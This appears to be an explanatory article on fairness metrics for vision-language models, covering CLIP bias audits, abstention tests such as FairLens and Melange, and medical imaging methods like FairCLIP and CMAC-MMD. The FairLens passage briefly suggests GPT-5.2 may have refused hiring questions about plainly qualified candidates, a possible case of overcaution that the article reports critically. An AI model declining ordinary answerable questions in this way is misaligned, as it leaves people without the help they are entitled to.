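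They also measured calibration error, the absolute difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For many objects, this error differed between pictures of men and pictures of women. This finding applies only to Detic and LSeg, because CLIP's similarities don't give probabilities when an image can have several labels. The paper describes a larger error for men as *better* calibration, so the stated direction of these gaps is unreliable.

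The protected attribute can also belong to the person who took the picture. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2024) compared pictures that blind and low-vision people took using assistive apps with ordinary web pictures. It tested 25 versions of CLIP on the same kind of task with each dataset. The tasks had the same number of labels and images, so that the difficulty of the label set wouldn't distort the comparison. Accuracy averaged 66.5% on the web pictures and 51.5% on the blind and low-vision users' pictures, and the gap ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 percentage points across the versions.

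Blur, poor lighting and odd framing explain part of the difference, and so does the subject matter. On clean close-ups taken by blind and low-vision users, CLIP recognised 58.9% of everyday objects but only 41.8% of objects that assist blind people, such as guide canes and Braille displays. In cluttered scenes the figures were 50.9% and 25.8%. Massiceti and colleagues found that the captions in three large training datasets mentioned everyday objects 16 to 17 times as often as assistive ones, after adjusting for the number of synonyms.

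With five example images of each object, the models' accuracy on the close-ups rose to 86.2% for assistive objects and 88.3% for everyday ones. In clutter, a gap of 14.6 points remained between the two groups. The image encoder could therefore tell many of the objects apart, and the words used to name them were part of the problem, much as they were for race categories in OpenAI's 2021 audit.

### What does more training data do?

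Massiceti and colleagues found that versions of CLIP trained on more data were more accurate on both kinds of object, but the accuracy gap between the two kinds stayed roughly constant. The larger datasets mostly repeated the same noun phrases. One dataset had seven times as many noun phrases in its captions as another, but less than four times as many different ones.

Training on more data can make a model more likely to give people insulting labels. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared models trained on 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, a public collection of web images. For each of a set of studio portraits, the models had to choose between "human being" and several insulting labels. The smaller-data model labelled 21.2% of Black women's faces "criminal", and the larger-data model labelled 41.3% that way. The average probability of "human being" across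 all the faces fell from 0.186 to 0.094. Both models were given the same labels, which matters because these percentages depend heavily on the label set, as OpenAI's test with the added label "child" showed.

*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* compared 43 CLIP models. It found human-like judgements of traits a face can't show, such as trustworthiness, only in models trained on the largest dataset.

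Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation that uses the same training objective on different data. They varied the model's size and the amount and source of its training data, and concluded that larger models and datasets aren't automatically fairer and that the data's source has the most influence on bias. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets, in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tested four multilingual models, including SigLIP 2, and did not find the reduction in bias that one might expect from training on many languages.

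### Removing near-duplicates

Developers also remove data to save money, and this can change the gaps between groups without changing overall accuracy. The method SemDeDup turns every image into a vector, sorts the vectors into clusters, and finds sets of nearly identical images within each cluster. From each set, it keeps the image furthest from the centre of the cluster. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) changes the last step. It uses written descriptions of 110 groups of people, tracks which group is least represented among the images kept so far, and keeps the image that best matches that group's description.

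They trained one CLIP model on all the LAION images they could still download, about 375 million, and two more on halves of that data, one chosen by each method. The right ImageNet label was among the model's top five 89.9% of the time with all the data and 89.7% with either half. The table shows the fairness results, where lower is better. Recall is the true positive rate, so the first five rows are equal opportunity gaps for the occupations and other classes of people in FACET. The last three rows are for searches of FairFace.

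| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, mean recall gap | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Gender, largest recall gap | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Skin tone, mean recall gap | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Middle-aged and younger, mean recall gap | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Middle-aged and older, mean recall gap | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Gender, MaxSkew@1000 | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
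| Race, MaxSkew@1000 | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Age, MaxSkew@1000 | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

SemDeDup made every gender measure in the table worse but improved all the age measures. FairDeDup undid much of the harm on gender and gave the best result on race, but the worst on two of the three age measures. Several of the changes are too small to trust. Slyman and colleagues trained only one model per dataset, so the variation between training runs is unknown, and they included classes with as few as 25 people in a group. At a recall of 50%, the gap between two groups of 25 has a standard error of about 14 points, so the largest gap in the table could easily have moved by 4 or 5 points by chance.

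### Newer encoders

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering 194 public encoders, including SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2. One of its benchmarks is the CelebA hair colour task, in which models are usually least accurate on blond men. The table gives averages, in percent, over the models trained on each dataset.

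| Training data | Image-text pairs | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original data | 400 million | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| CommonCrawl, lightly filtered | 2.5 billion | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| DFNDR-2B, curated | 2 billion | 78.4 | 78.0 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 2.5 billion | 77.4 | 84.2 |
| DFN-5B, curated | 5 billion | 83.4 | 86.2 |
| WebLI (SigLIP and SigLIP 2) | 10 billion | 75.9 | 84.7 |

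Models trained on newer and larger datasets generally do better for their worst group, and the best single model, a version of SigLIP, reached 89.2%. Model designs also vary across the datasets, so the table can't isolate the effect of the data.

Sarridis and colleagues report that curating the training data improves worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. That figure comes from comparing models trained on DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl on the UrbanCars benchmark, which shows cars pasted onto misleading backgrounds and has no groups of people. On CelebA, the two datasets yield worst-group accuracies 0.3 points apart.

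Making the model larger didn't improve accuracy for the worst group. In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost 0.56 points on CelebA's worst group, blond men. The test has 180 blond men, so 0.56 points is one photograph, and the safest reading is that size made no difference for this group.

### When a model can decline to answer

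A zero-shot classifier always picks a label, but a generative model can answer that it can't tell. When the question is whether a person is a security threat, declining to answer is correct, because nothing in a face indicates that. Tests of generative models therefore have to count abstentions as well as answers.

Suppose four models see 100 men and 100 women and must answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" when asked whether each person is likely to be a threat. The numbers are invented, and each pair lists men first.

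| Model | "Yes" | "No" | "Cannot tell" | Demographic parity gap for "yes" | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses everyone | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Clears everyone | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Always declines | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Nearly always declines | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 98, 99 | 1 point | 98.5% |

Judged by the demographic parity gap alone, a model that calls everybody a threat beats one that accuses three people out of 200.

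In *FairLens*, published in September 2026, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza used several measures to separate such cases. They showed eight models 1,505 faces from UTKFace, all of adults aged 25 to 65, and asked 38 multiple-choice questions about hiring, law and health care. For 21 of the questions the right answer is "cannot tell". Most of the others state the evidence, for example that a candidate has all the qualifications for a job, and the right answer follows from it. Three of the measures are

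adverse-outcome gap = largest difference between groups in the share of answers that are unfavourable to the person

association rate = share of unanswerable questions that the model answers anyway

soundness = share of all questions on which the model gives the right answer, including "cannot tell" where that is right

The adverse-outcome gap is a demographic parity gap. The association rate is the opposite of an abstention rate, and its gap is the largest difference in that rate between any two groups. The table gives averages over the three fields, with rates in percent and gaps in percentage points.

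| Model | Soundness | Adverse-outcome gap | Association rate | Association gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| InternVL3 | 88.1 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7 | 2.0 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8 | 1.2 | 31.9 | 8.1 |
| CogVLM | 62.3 | 2.1 | 30.6 | 2.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0 | 4.0 | 82.2 | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9 | 6.2 | 99.0 | 0.7 |

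Llama-3.2-Vision has the smallest association gap because it guesses about almost everyone. When a rate averages 99% over two groups of equal size, the groups can't be more than 2 points apart. Ovis2.5 has a gap ten times as large, although it declines to guess in about 95% of cases. Llama-3.2-Vision ranks last on the adverse-outcome gap, so that measure did detect a problem, but it doesn't show how often the model makes things up.

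A model with small gaps can also be overly cautious. GPT-5.2 has the smallest adverse-outcome gap, but only 67.4% soundness on the hiring questions, compared with 98.5% for Ovis2.5. Most of those questions state that the candidate is qualified. GPT-5.2 may have refused to answer some of them, and *FairLens* scores a reply that matches none of the options as unsound but not as unfavourable. It may also have turned down qualified candidates from every group at similar rates. The published averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

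Khazaie, Radwan and Raza recommend reporting ratios along with gaps. On health care questions, InternVL3 gave unfavourable answers 0.9% of the time for Black faces and 0.1% of the time for Asian faces, a gap of 0.8 percentage points but a ratio of nine to one. That ratio is fragile because the test has 171 Asian faces and 6 health care questions with an unfavourable option, or about 1,000 answers, so 0.1% is a single answer. The paper gives no confidence intervals and doesn't combine attributes.

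### Does giving reasons help?

Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, tested whether models stereotype less when they must explain their answers. Five open models each chose one of 32 occupations for each of 420 FairFace faces, with 30 faces for every combination of race and gender. The list included "Criminal", and the prompt required the models to choose a label despite the limited context.

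With or without explanations, the models gave the labels "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" mostly to women and "Business Owner" and "Criminal" mostly to men. They labelled Indian women homemakers or social workers more often than women of any other race. The number of "Criminal" labels fell from 8 to 5 when the models were asked for explanations, but a difference of 3 in 2,100 answers is too small to show that explanations help.

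The models' explanations are more informative. One model gave a smile as its reason for calling a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker. One model cited a turban as a reason to answer "Criminal", and another cited it as a reason to answer "Homemaker". If the same feature supports different answers for different people, it probably didn't decide the answer. Desai and colleagues conclude that the explanations often look like justifications produced after the fact.

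### Failing to see, or seeing and guessing?

A model might answer "unknown" because it is careful, or because it can't make out the people in the picture. In *Melange* (October 2026), Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet designed a test to distinguish these two reasons. They started from existing written questions about two people, such as a high schooler and an older adult, whose text doesn't settle the answer. They then generated 126,400 pictures of the same situations and asked 23 open models to choose the person on the left, the person on the right, or "unknown". The fairness score is the share of "unknown" answers, and random guessing would score about 0.33.

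Every model scored lower with pictures than with text, by 0.29 on average. To check whether the models could see the difference between the two people, Rezaei and colleagues asked seven of them questions such as which person looked wealthier. All seven were right between 90.5% and 93.1% of the time, but their fairness scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.90. LLaVA-OneVision-7B identified the attribute in 92.6% of cases, about as often as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, but in the fairness test it answered "unknown" 8% of the time, compared with about 90% for the Qwen model. When Rezaei and colleagues counted only the pictures that a model had read correctly, its fairness score barely changed, so misread pictures can't explain the low scores.

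They also checked which person the models chose when they did choose. Each situation comes with two opposite questions, such as who is out of touch with modern times and who is up to date. A model that always favours the stereotype picks the older adult for the first and the high schooler for the second. A count that ignores the wording cancels these out and gives about 50%, just as signed gaps cancel in an average. After they corrected for this, 72.5% of the choices made from pictures matched the stereotype.

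The correct answer to every question in *Melange* is "unknown", so a model that always gave that answer would get a perfect score. *FairLens* avoids this limitation. The pictures in *Melange* are also synthetic, and the image generator may have given some groups different clothes or expressions.

### Which results can be compared?

The two abstention tests, *FairLens* and *Melange*, ranked the models they share in the same order. InternVL3 declined most often, followed by Qwen2.5-VL and then Qwen3-VL, although the tests used slightly different sizes of InternVL3. The rates differed widely, however. Qwen2.5-VL guessed on 13% of the unanswerable questions in *FairLens* and 34% in *Melange*, which shows two people side by side and encourages the model to choose between them.

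Audits with very different designs have also found that models associate crime and threat with men more often than with women. This was true of CLIP in OpenAI's audit, of BLIP-2 on FHIBE, and of the five models that Desai and colleagues tested. The sizes of these gaps can't be compared across audits, because each used its own images and list of possible answers.

More training data went with more "criminal" labels in the LAION comparison, but with better worst-group accuracy in the tests by Sarridis and colleagues. Both results can be true because the LAION comparison measures whether a face is closer to an insult than to "human being", while the other tests measure whether the model recognises blond hair on a man. A larger dataset can improve a model's recognition of hair while also teaching it more slurs.

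How a study counts neutral answers can also change the size of the gap it reports. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) subtracts the error rate for women from the error rate for men. It also reports a "reveal rate", the share of captions that mention gender at all. Suppose two models each get the gender wrong in 10% of the captions that mention it. If one mentions gender in 90% of its captions and the other in 20%, their error rates over all captions are 9% and 2%, a difference due only to how often they mention gender. On FHIBE, CLIP tends to leave men's gender unspecified, which would lower the men's error rate in the same way but not the women's.

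Even the direction of a gap can depend on the photographs used. Xiang and colleagues found that software for detecting people worked better for darker skin on FHIBE but better for lighter skin on FACET. They looked for an explanation in FHIBE's detailed annotations and found that one detector did worse when parts of the body were hidden. When most of the body was visible, its accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone.

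## What do the metrics show when CLIP-style models read medical images?

Disease rates often differ between groups, so a medical model that diagnoses every group at the same rate can miss disease in one and raise false alarms in another. In HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 close-up images of skin lesions, 37.7% of the lesions from men over 60 are malignant, compared with 6.3% of those from women aged 40 or under (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025, *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*).

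A model that flags 20% of the lesions in each group has a demographic parity gap of zero. But it misses at least 47% of the cancers in the older men, and at least 68% of the lesions it flags in the younger women are false alarms.

The two errors also have different consequences. A false alarm can lead to worry and an unnecessary biopsy, while a missed cancer delays treatment. Studies of screening models therefore focus on missed cases, though most still report the parity gap.

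### AUC, equity-scaled AUC and missed diagnoses

Most medical studies report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. Many papers multiply the AUC by 100.

The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate or on any one cut-off, but a clinic has to choose a cut-off to make a diagnosis. Suppose a model scores every sick man 0.8, every healthy man 0.6, every sick woman 0.4 and every healthy woman 0.2. The AUC is 1 within each group. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the model diagnoses all the men and none of the women, so it misses every sick woman.

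The same problem occurs with real models. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (2026) tested three generative models on sets of 1,500 chest X-rays, with equal numbers of men and women and of sick and healthy patients. GPT-5.4 had the best overall AUC but very rarely diagnosed disease when it had to answer yes or no. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected more of the disease but also raised more false alarms. Differences between the sexes were mostly modest.

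Equity-scaled AUC lowers the overall AUC when the groups' AUCs differ from it:

equity-scaled AUC = AUC / (1 + sum over groups of |AUC − AUC of that group|)

If the overall AUC is 0.773 and three groups have AUCs of 0.797, 0.736 and 0.778, the groups' differences from the overall AUC add up to about 0.067 and the equity-scaled AUC is 0.724. Because the equity-scaled AUC combines accuracy and fairness, it can rise while the differences between groups grow, as long as the overall AUC rises enough. Its formula also adds a term for every group, so scores for two genders and for seven races aren't comparable.

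The equal opportunity gap, which medical studies usually call the gap in true positive rate, equals the gap in the rate of missed diagnoses. A gap of 0.26 means the model misses 26 more of every 100 sick people in the worst-served group than in the best-served one.

### FairCLIP and the attempt to reproduce it

Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, often without early symptoms, and can cause permanent blindness. *FairCLIP* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Harvard-FairVLMed, a dataset of 10,000 patients who received glaucoma care at a Boston hospital. Each patient has an eye scan, a clinical note and a record of race, gender, ethnicity, preferred language, age and marital status. Of the patients, 7,690 are White, 1,491 are Black and 819 are Asian.

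A simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors had an AUC of 79.7 for Asian patients, 77.8 for White patients and 73.6 for Black patients. Its AUC was 80.9 for men and 74.3 for women.

FairCLIP is a method for reducing such differences by fine-tuning CLIP on the scans and summaries of the notes, with a penalty added to the usual loss. The model computes the similarity between each patient's scan and note, and the penalty grows when the distribution of these similarities in one group differs from the distribution in the whole batch. The difference is measured by the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly the work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Luo and colleagues reported that the fine-tuned model, which diagnoses by zero-shot classification, significantly improved both fairness and accuracy.

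Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated the experiments. The table gives demographic parity gaps in percentage points, first for CLIP fine-tuned without the penalty and then for FairCLIP. Each figure is a mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Attribute | Luo and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | Luo and colleagues, ViT-L/14 | Bakker and colleagues, ViT-B/16 |
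|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 15.35 ± 6.50 → 6.07 ± 2.44 | 10.10 ± 9.44 → 17.79 ± 4.86 | 8.75 ± 5.72 → 11.77 ± 6.82 |
| Gender | 4.34 ± 0.66 → 0.84 ± 0.25 | 2.93 ± 3.17 → 5.82 ± 1.22 | 2.97 ± 3.08 → 5.69 ± 1.23 |
| Ethnicity | 8.86 ± 5.95 → 9.12 ± 3.25 | 7.78 ± 5.50 → 9.44 ± 3.28 | 11.36 ± 4.85 → 5.53 ± 5.50 |
| Language | 11.11 ± 2.42 → 7.34 ± 4.63 | 7.62 ± 5.39 → 11.63 ± 3.53 | 7.35 ± 6.05 → 5.25 ± 5.04 |

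Even in the original results, the parity gap widened for all four attributes in the larger model, ViT-L/14. The AUC rose by 0.9 to 2.4 points in every comparison, but in the reproduction it fell from 70.1 to between 64.2 and 66.3.

Many of the standard deviations are as large as the changes they accompany. The baseline also varied between two versions of the same experiment. The race gap for CLIP without the penalty was 15.35 points in one study and 8.75 in the other. Luo and colleagues reported their clearest gain for gender, where the gap fell by 3.5 points and the runs agreed closely, but the gender gap rose by 2.7 points in the reproduction.

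The language results may reflect little more than chance. About 1.7% of the patients prefer Spanish and 0.8% another language, so a test set of 2,000 has roughly 34 patients in the first group and 16 in the second. With groups this small, an unbiased model that diagnosed glaucoma in half of all patients would show an average parity gap of about 14 points, which is larger than any language gap in the table.

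Bakker and colleagues confirmed that classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors work better for Asian, male and non-Hispanic patients. They found only weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning reduces these differences, and no support for the claim that FairCLIP improves fairness and accuracy.

They also found that the published code didn't match the paper. It used a different formula for the similarities and rescaled each group's similarities before comparing them. It also used the test set to choose which version of the model to keep, which tends to make that version look better than it would on new patients. With corrected code, the model trained for fairness on gender did about as well as one given ordinary fine-tuning, with an AUC of 70.0 and a parity gap of 1.57 ± 2.13 points. The model trained for fairness on race had an AUC of only 59.5.

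In the reproduction, the penalty cut the Sinkhorn distance for Black patients from about 12,000 to 31, as intended, but the diagnoses were no fairer. A likely reason is that the penalty acts on how well a scan matches its own note, while the diagnosis depends on whether the scan is closer to "A photo of glaucoma" or "A photo of non-glaucoma". Two groups' scans can match their notes equally well and still differ in how often they are closer to the wrong prompt.

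### FairEnc

Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026), in *FairEnc*, tried to reduce bias for race, gender, ethnicity and language in a single model, whereas FairCLIP needs a separate model for each attribute. Their method, published in May 2026, has three parts:

- A language model rewrites each clinical note once without demographic details and five times with random ones. Training then pulls the vectors of these versions together, so that the text encoder learns to ignore the details.
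- A penalty reduces the statistical dependence between the image vectors and the patients' groups.
- A second network tries to guess each patient's group from the image vector, while the image encoder learns to make it fail.

The table compares zero-shot results on Harvard-FairVLMed, again over three runs. The first four rows are parity gaps in percentage points.

| | CLIP | FairCLIP | FairEnc |
|---|---|---|---|
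| Race | 9.67 ± 4.95 | 5.45 ± 3.70 | 3.20 ± 0.89 |
| Gender | 3.48 ± 1.63 | 3.97 ± 1.67 | 2.10 ± 0.73 |
| Ethnicity | 5.27 ± 2.18 | 4.98 ± 5.54 | 7.31 ± 1.30 |
| Language | 10.10 ± 0.61 | 9.80 ± 4.34 | 7.94 ± 2.05 |
| AUC | 68.42 ± 0.88 | 63.48 to 66.47 | 73.98 ± 3.00 |

FairEnc had the highest AUC for every group, and its fairness gaps varied less between runs than FairCLIP's. The exception on fairness was ethnicity, where FairEnc's parity gap was wider than CLIP's, although the AUC for Hispanic patients rose from 62.2 to 65.1.

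The fairness gains depend heavily on the three weights that control the strength of the three parts. Elhabebe and colleagues tried halving and doubling each weight. The average parity gap over the four attributes was 5.1 points with the chosen weights and between 6.9 and 10.7 with the others. Unmodified CLIP averages 7.1, so five of the six nearby settings were less fair than CLIP by this measure. The result with the chosen weights may be partly due to luck.

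Elhabebe and colleagues also tested the models on 1,158 eye photographs from 656 patients in Egypt, after training a simple classifier on each model's image vectors. FairEnc's parity gap was about half of CLIP's for gender (1.1 points against 2.2) and for age (1.9 against 4.2). But FairEnc's AUC was lower overall (71.7 against 75.1), for both genders and for all three age groups, so the narrower gaps came with levelling down.

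### The gap in diagnostic certainty

Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of attributes. They divided the HAM10000 patients into six subgroups by gender and three age bands, and the Harvard-FairVLMed patients into eight by gender, two age bands and race. They reduced race to White and non-White because finer categories would have left some subgroups with fewer than 50 images. This merged Black patients, the worst-served racial group in the classifier test by Luo and colleagues, with Asian patients, the best-served, so a poor result for Black patients might not show in the average.

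They argue that fairness tests overlook how certain a model is. They define the certainty for a patient as the probability that the model gives to the correct diagnosis:

certainty gap = highest average certainty in any subgroup − lowest average certainty in any subgroup

A certainty near 0.5 means that the model scores the two diagnoses about equally, so small changes in the image could reverse its answer, while a certainty near 0 means that it strongly favors the wrong diagnosis.

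Fine-tuning made this second problem worse for some patients. Among White women up to 60, the share of predictions with a certainty between 0.40 and 0.60 fell from 63% to 4%, but the share of glaucoma cases the model found fell from 80% to 17%. The original model wasn't necessarily better, since a model that diagnoses glaucoma in nearly everyone also finds most cases, but the fine-tuned model confidently missed most cases in this group.

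Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned eight vision-language models on skin lesions. This raised the AUC of every model by 0.20 to 0.43, but widened the gap in true positive rate between groups in seven of them. Some of the models classified lesions so poorly before fine-tuning that there was little room for a gap. MedCLIP's AUC rose by 0.43, so it can't have been above 0.57 before.

Their remedy, CMAC-MMD, adds a penalty during fine-tuning. For each image, it computes a margin:

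margin = similarity to the matching text − highest similarity to any other text

The penalty then compares the margins of every pair of subgroups in the batch, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average closeness within group 1 + average closeness within group 2 − 2 × average closeness between the groups

The closeness of two margins is 1 if they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose every margin in one subgroup is 2, while half of those in another are 4 and half are 0. Both averages are 2, but the MMD² is about 1.2 if closeness is exp(−difference² / 2), so the penalty still pushes the two distributions together. This matters because half the cases in the second subgroup are borderline, which is not apparent from its average. The model needs patients' demographic data for the penalty during training, but not to make a diagnosis.

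### What the certainty penalty achieved

The table gives the main results. Reweighting and CDANN are older methods. Reweighting gives some training images more influence according to their subgroup, and CDANN trains a model to hide group membership.

| Test | Method | AUC | Parity gap | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Standard fine-tuning | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Skin lesions | Reweighting | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
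| Skin lesions | CDANN | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Skin lesions | CMAC-MMD | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Glaucoma | Standard fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Glaucoma | FairCLIP, race only | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Glaucoma | FairCLIP, all attributes | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Glaucoma | CMAC-MMD | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

CMAC-MMD had the smallest gaps on both tests, but on skin lesions the two older methods did almost as well on AUC and missed diagnoses. The parity gap is also a poor guide here because the share of malignant lesions in the skin test set ranges from 4.8% in one subgroup to 35.4% in another. Even a perfect model would therefore have a parity gap of 0.31. CMAC-MMD is already at that level, so narrowing the gap further would require misclassifying some lesions.

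Zhang and colleagues also counted the cases that each model missed in each subgroup, and these counts give different gaps in true positive rate from the published ones. For skin cancer, the gap falls from 0.28 to 0.20 based on the counts and from 0.50 to 0.26 in the published results. For glaucoma, it rises from 0.30 to 0.32 based on the counts but falls from 0.41 to 0.31 in the published results. The published gaps average three training runs and the counts may come from one, which could explain part of the discrepancy. The table shows the glaucoma counts.

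| Subgroup | Patients with glaucoma | Found, standard fine-tuning | Found, CMAC-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women up to 60, White | 37 | 2 (5%) | 3 (8%) |
| Women up to 60, non-White | 43 | 8 (19%) | 10 (23%) |
| Women over 60, White | 119 | 33 (28%) | 38 (32%) |
| Women over 60, non-White | 65 | 21 (32%) | 25 (38%) |
| Men up to 60, White | 77 | 6 (8%) | 8 (10%) |
| Men up to 60, non-White | 94 | 13 (14%) | 15 (16%) |
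| Men over 60, White | 226 | 68 (30%) | 77 (34%) |
| Men over 60, non-White | 60 | 21 (35%) | 24 (40%) |
| Everyone | 721 | 172 (24%) | 200 (28%) |

The new model found more glaucoma cases in every subgroup but still missed 72% of them overall. The subgroup labels also need checking, because the test set has 226 non-White men aged 60 or under, while Zhang and colleagues report only 162 in the whole dataset.

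The size of the improvement on skin cancer is uncertain because some subgroups contain few cancers. Zhang and colleagues required at least 100 images in each subgroup, but a true positive rate depends only on the patients who have the disease, and two of the six test subgroups have 13 and 8 cancers. For women up to 40, the model found 8 of 13 cancers before and 11 of 13 after, with Wilson intervals of 36% to 82% and 58% to 96%. The reported p-value for the change in the gap, below 0.0001, seems to come from a test that treats each gap as a proportion of all 2,000 or so test images.

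The gap also narrowed on BCN20000, a separate collection of about 12,000 skin images, from 0.23 with standard fine-tuning to 0.15 with CMAC-MMD. But CMAC-MMD's AUC fell from 0.97 on HAM10000 to 0.76 on BCN20000, where standard fine-tuning had a similar AUC of 0.77.

### Comparison with radiologists

A model's gaps between groups are easier to judge alongside those of the doctors whose work it might do. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared CheXzero, a version of CLIP trained further on chest X-rays and their accompanying reports, with three radiologists on 666 X-rays. They measured the gaps between women and men, older and younger adults, White and Black patients, and White men and Black women.

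CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better on three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, with AUCs between 0.917 and 0.938. But on all three, the gap in missed diagnoses between demographic groups was larger for the model than for the radiologists, especially between White men and Black women.

On a much larger set of X-rays from a Boston hospital, Yang and colleagues measured how often the model labelled sick patients "no finding". The rate was higher for women, Black patients and adults aged 18 to 40, and higher still for Black women. The rates for women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points.

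Radiologists guessing a patient's race from an X-ray did barely better than chance, but a simple classifier trained on CheXzero's internal vectors identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Yang and colleagues suggest that this information may drive the gaps, but its presence doesn't show that the model uses it to diagnose.

The evidence that the model's gaps are larger than the radiologists' is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of those gaps. On a Spanish dataset, the largest difference between men and women was 24.1 points, for a finding with only 102 images. The reported confidence interval is 22.5 to 26.0, but with so few images the margin should be more than 10 points either way. The comparison also used only three radiologists, and Yang and colleagues say that more would make it stronger.

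CLIP-style models are not always less fair than conventional ones. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a conventional classifier, trained on labelled X-rays, that had nearly the same AUC for "no finding" (0.84 against 0.85). CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on the Boston data, while the conventional classifier generally had smaller gaps on the four datasets from elsewhere.

Accuracy gaps between groups can persist even when a doctor makes the final decision. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of primary care physicians diagnosing skin disease, in which AI assistance widened the difference in accuracy between diagnoses on light and dark skin by five percentage points.

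## When a method narrows the gap, is any group better served?

Suppose a model correctly labels 70% of photographs of older women and 90% of photographs of everyone else. A developer applies a method meant to make the model fairer, and the accuracy gap falls from 20 points to 10. The table uses invented accuracies to show the three ways this can happen, followed by a change that widens the gap.

| | Older women | Everyone else | Gap |
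|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 90% | 20 |
| The worse-off group gains | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| The better-off group loses | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| Both groups lose | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| Both groups gain | 75% | 96% | 21 |

The first three changes are equally good when judged by the gap, and the last is the worst, although it is the only one that helps everybody. Worst-group accuracy is a better guide, but it doesn't capture the harm when only the better-off group loses accuracy, because it stays at 70%.

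Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group rather than better for the others. The gap shrank this way in the experiment that made CLIP forget young women, where all but one group lost accuracy.

### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods often level down and that the usual way of reporting results hides this. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it finds 90 of every 100 future cases among white patients and 70 of every 100 among Black patients. The developer first makes it flag more of the Black patients it is unsure about. It then finds 80 of every 100 cases among Black patients but raises more false alarms, and flagging even more patients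 would cause too many.

The developer can still close the gap by having the system clear some white patients it would have flagged, so that it finds only 80 of every 100 cases among them too. Ten more white patients in every 100 with the disease then go undetected, and no Black patient is better off.

Developers can lower one group's true positive rate without intending to. Equal opportunity doesn't specify what the shared rate should be, so a developer looks for the most accurate model that meets the condition. Changing the model's answers loses the least accuracy where the model is least certain, and both groups have such cases. Moving both groups' rates towards the middle therefore loses less accuracy than raising one group's rate to the other's level. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that this is the optimal strategy for a well-calibrated classifier.

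They also cite a study of computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues, which found that most fairness methods improved equal opportunity by lowering the average true positive rate of every group.

An alternative to requiring equal rates across groups is a minimum rate constraint, which sets a floor for every group, for example that the system must find at least 80% of cases in each. Lowering the better-off group's rate does not help meet the floor. On US census data, this constraint raised women's selection rate as much as ordinary parity training did, without lowering men's.

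For a given gap, the method usually loses more accuracy than an equality constraint does. It also uses a different cut-off for each group, so the system needs each person's group label when it makes a decision, and few applications of CLIP-style models have those labels.

### When a loss can be justified

Strict egalitarians hold that equality is good in itself, so a more equal outcome is better in one respect even if nobody gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that most egalitarians also value welfare, and that equality alone is a poor reason to accept missed cancers.

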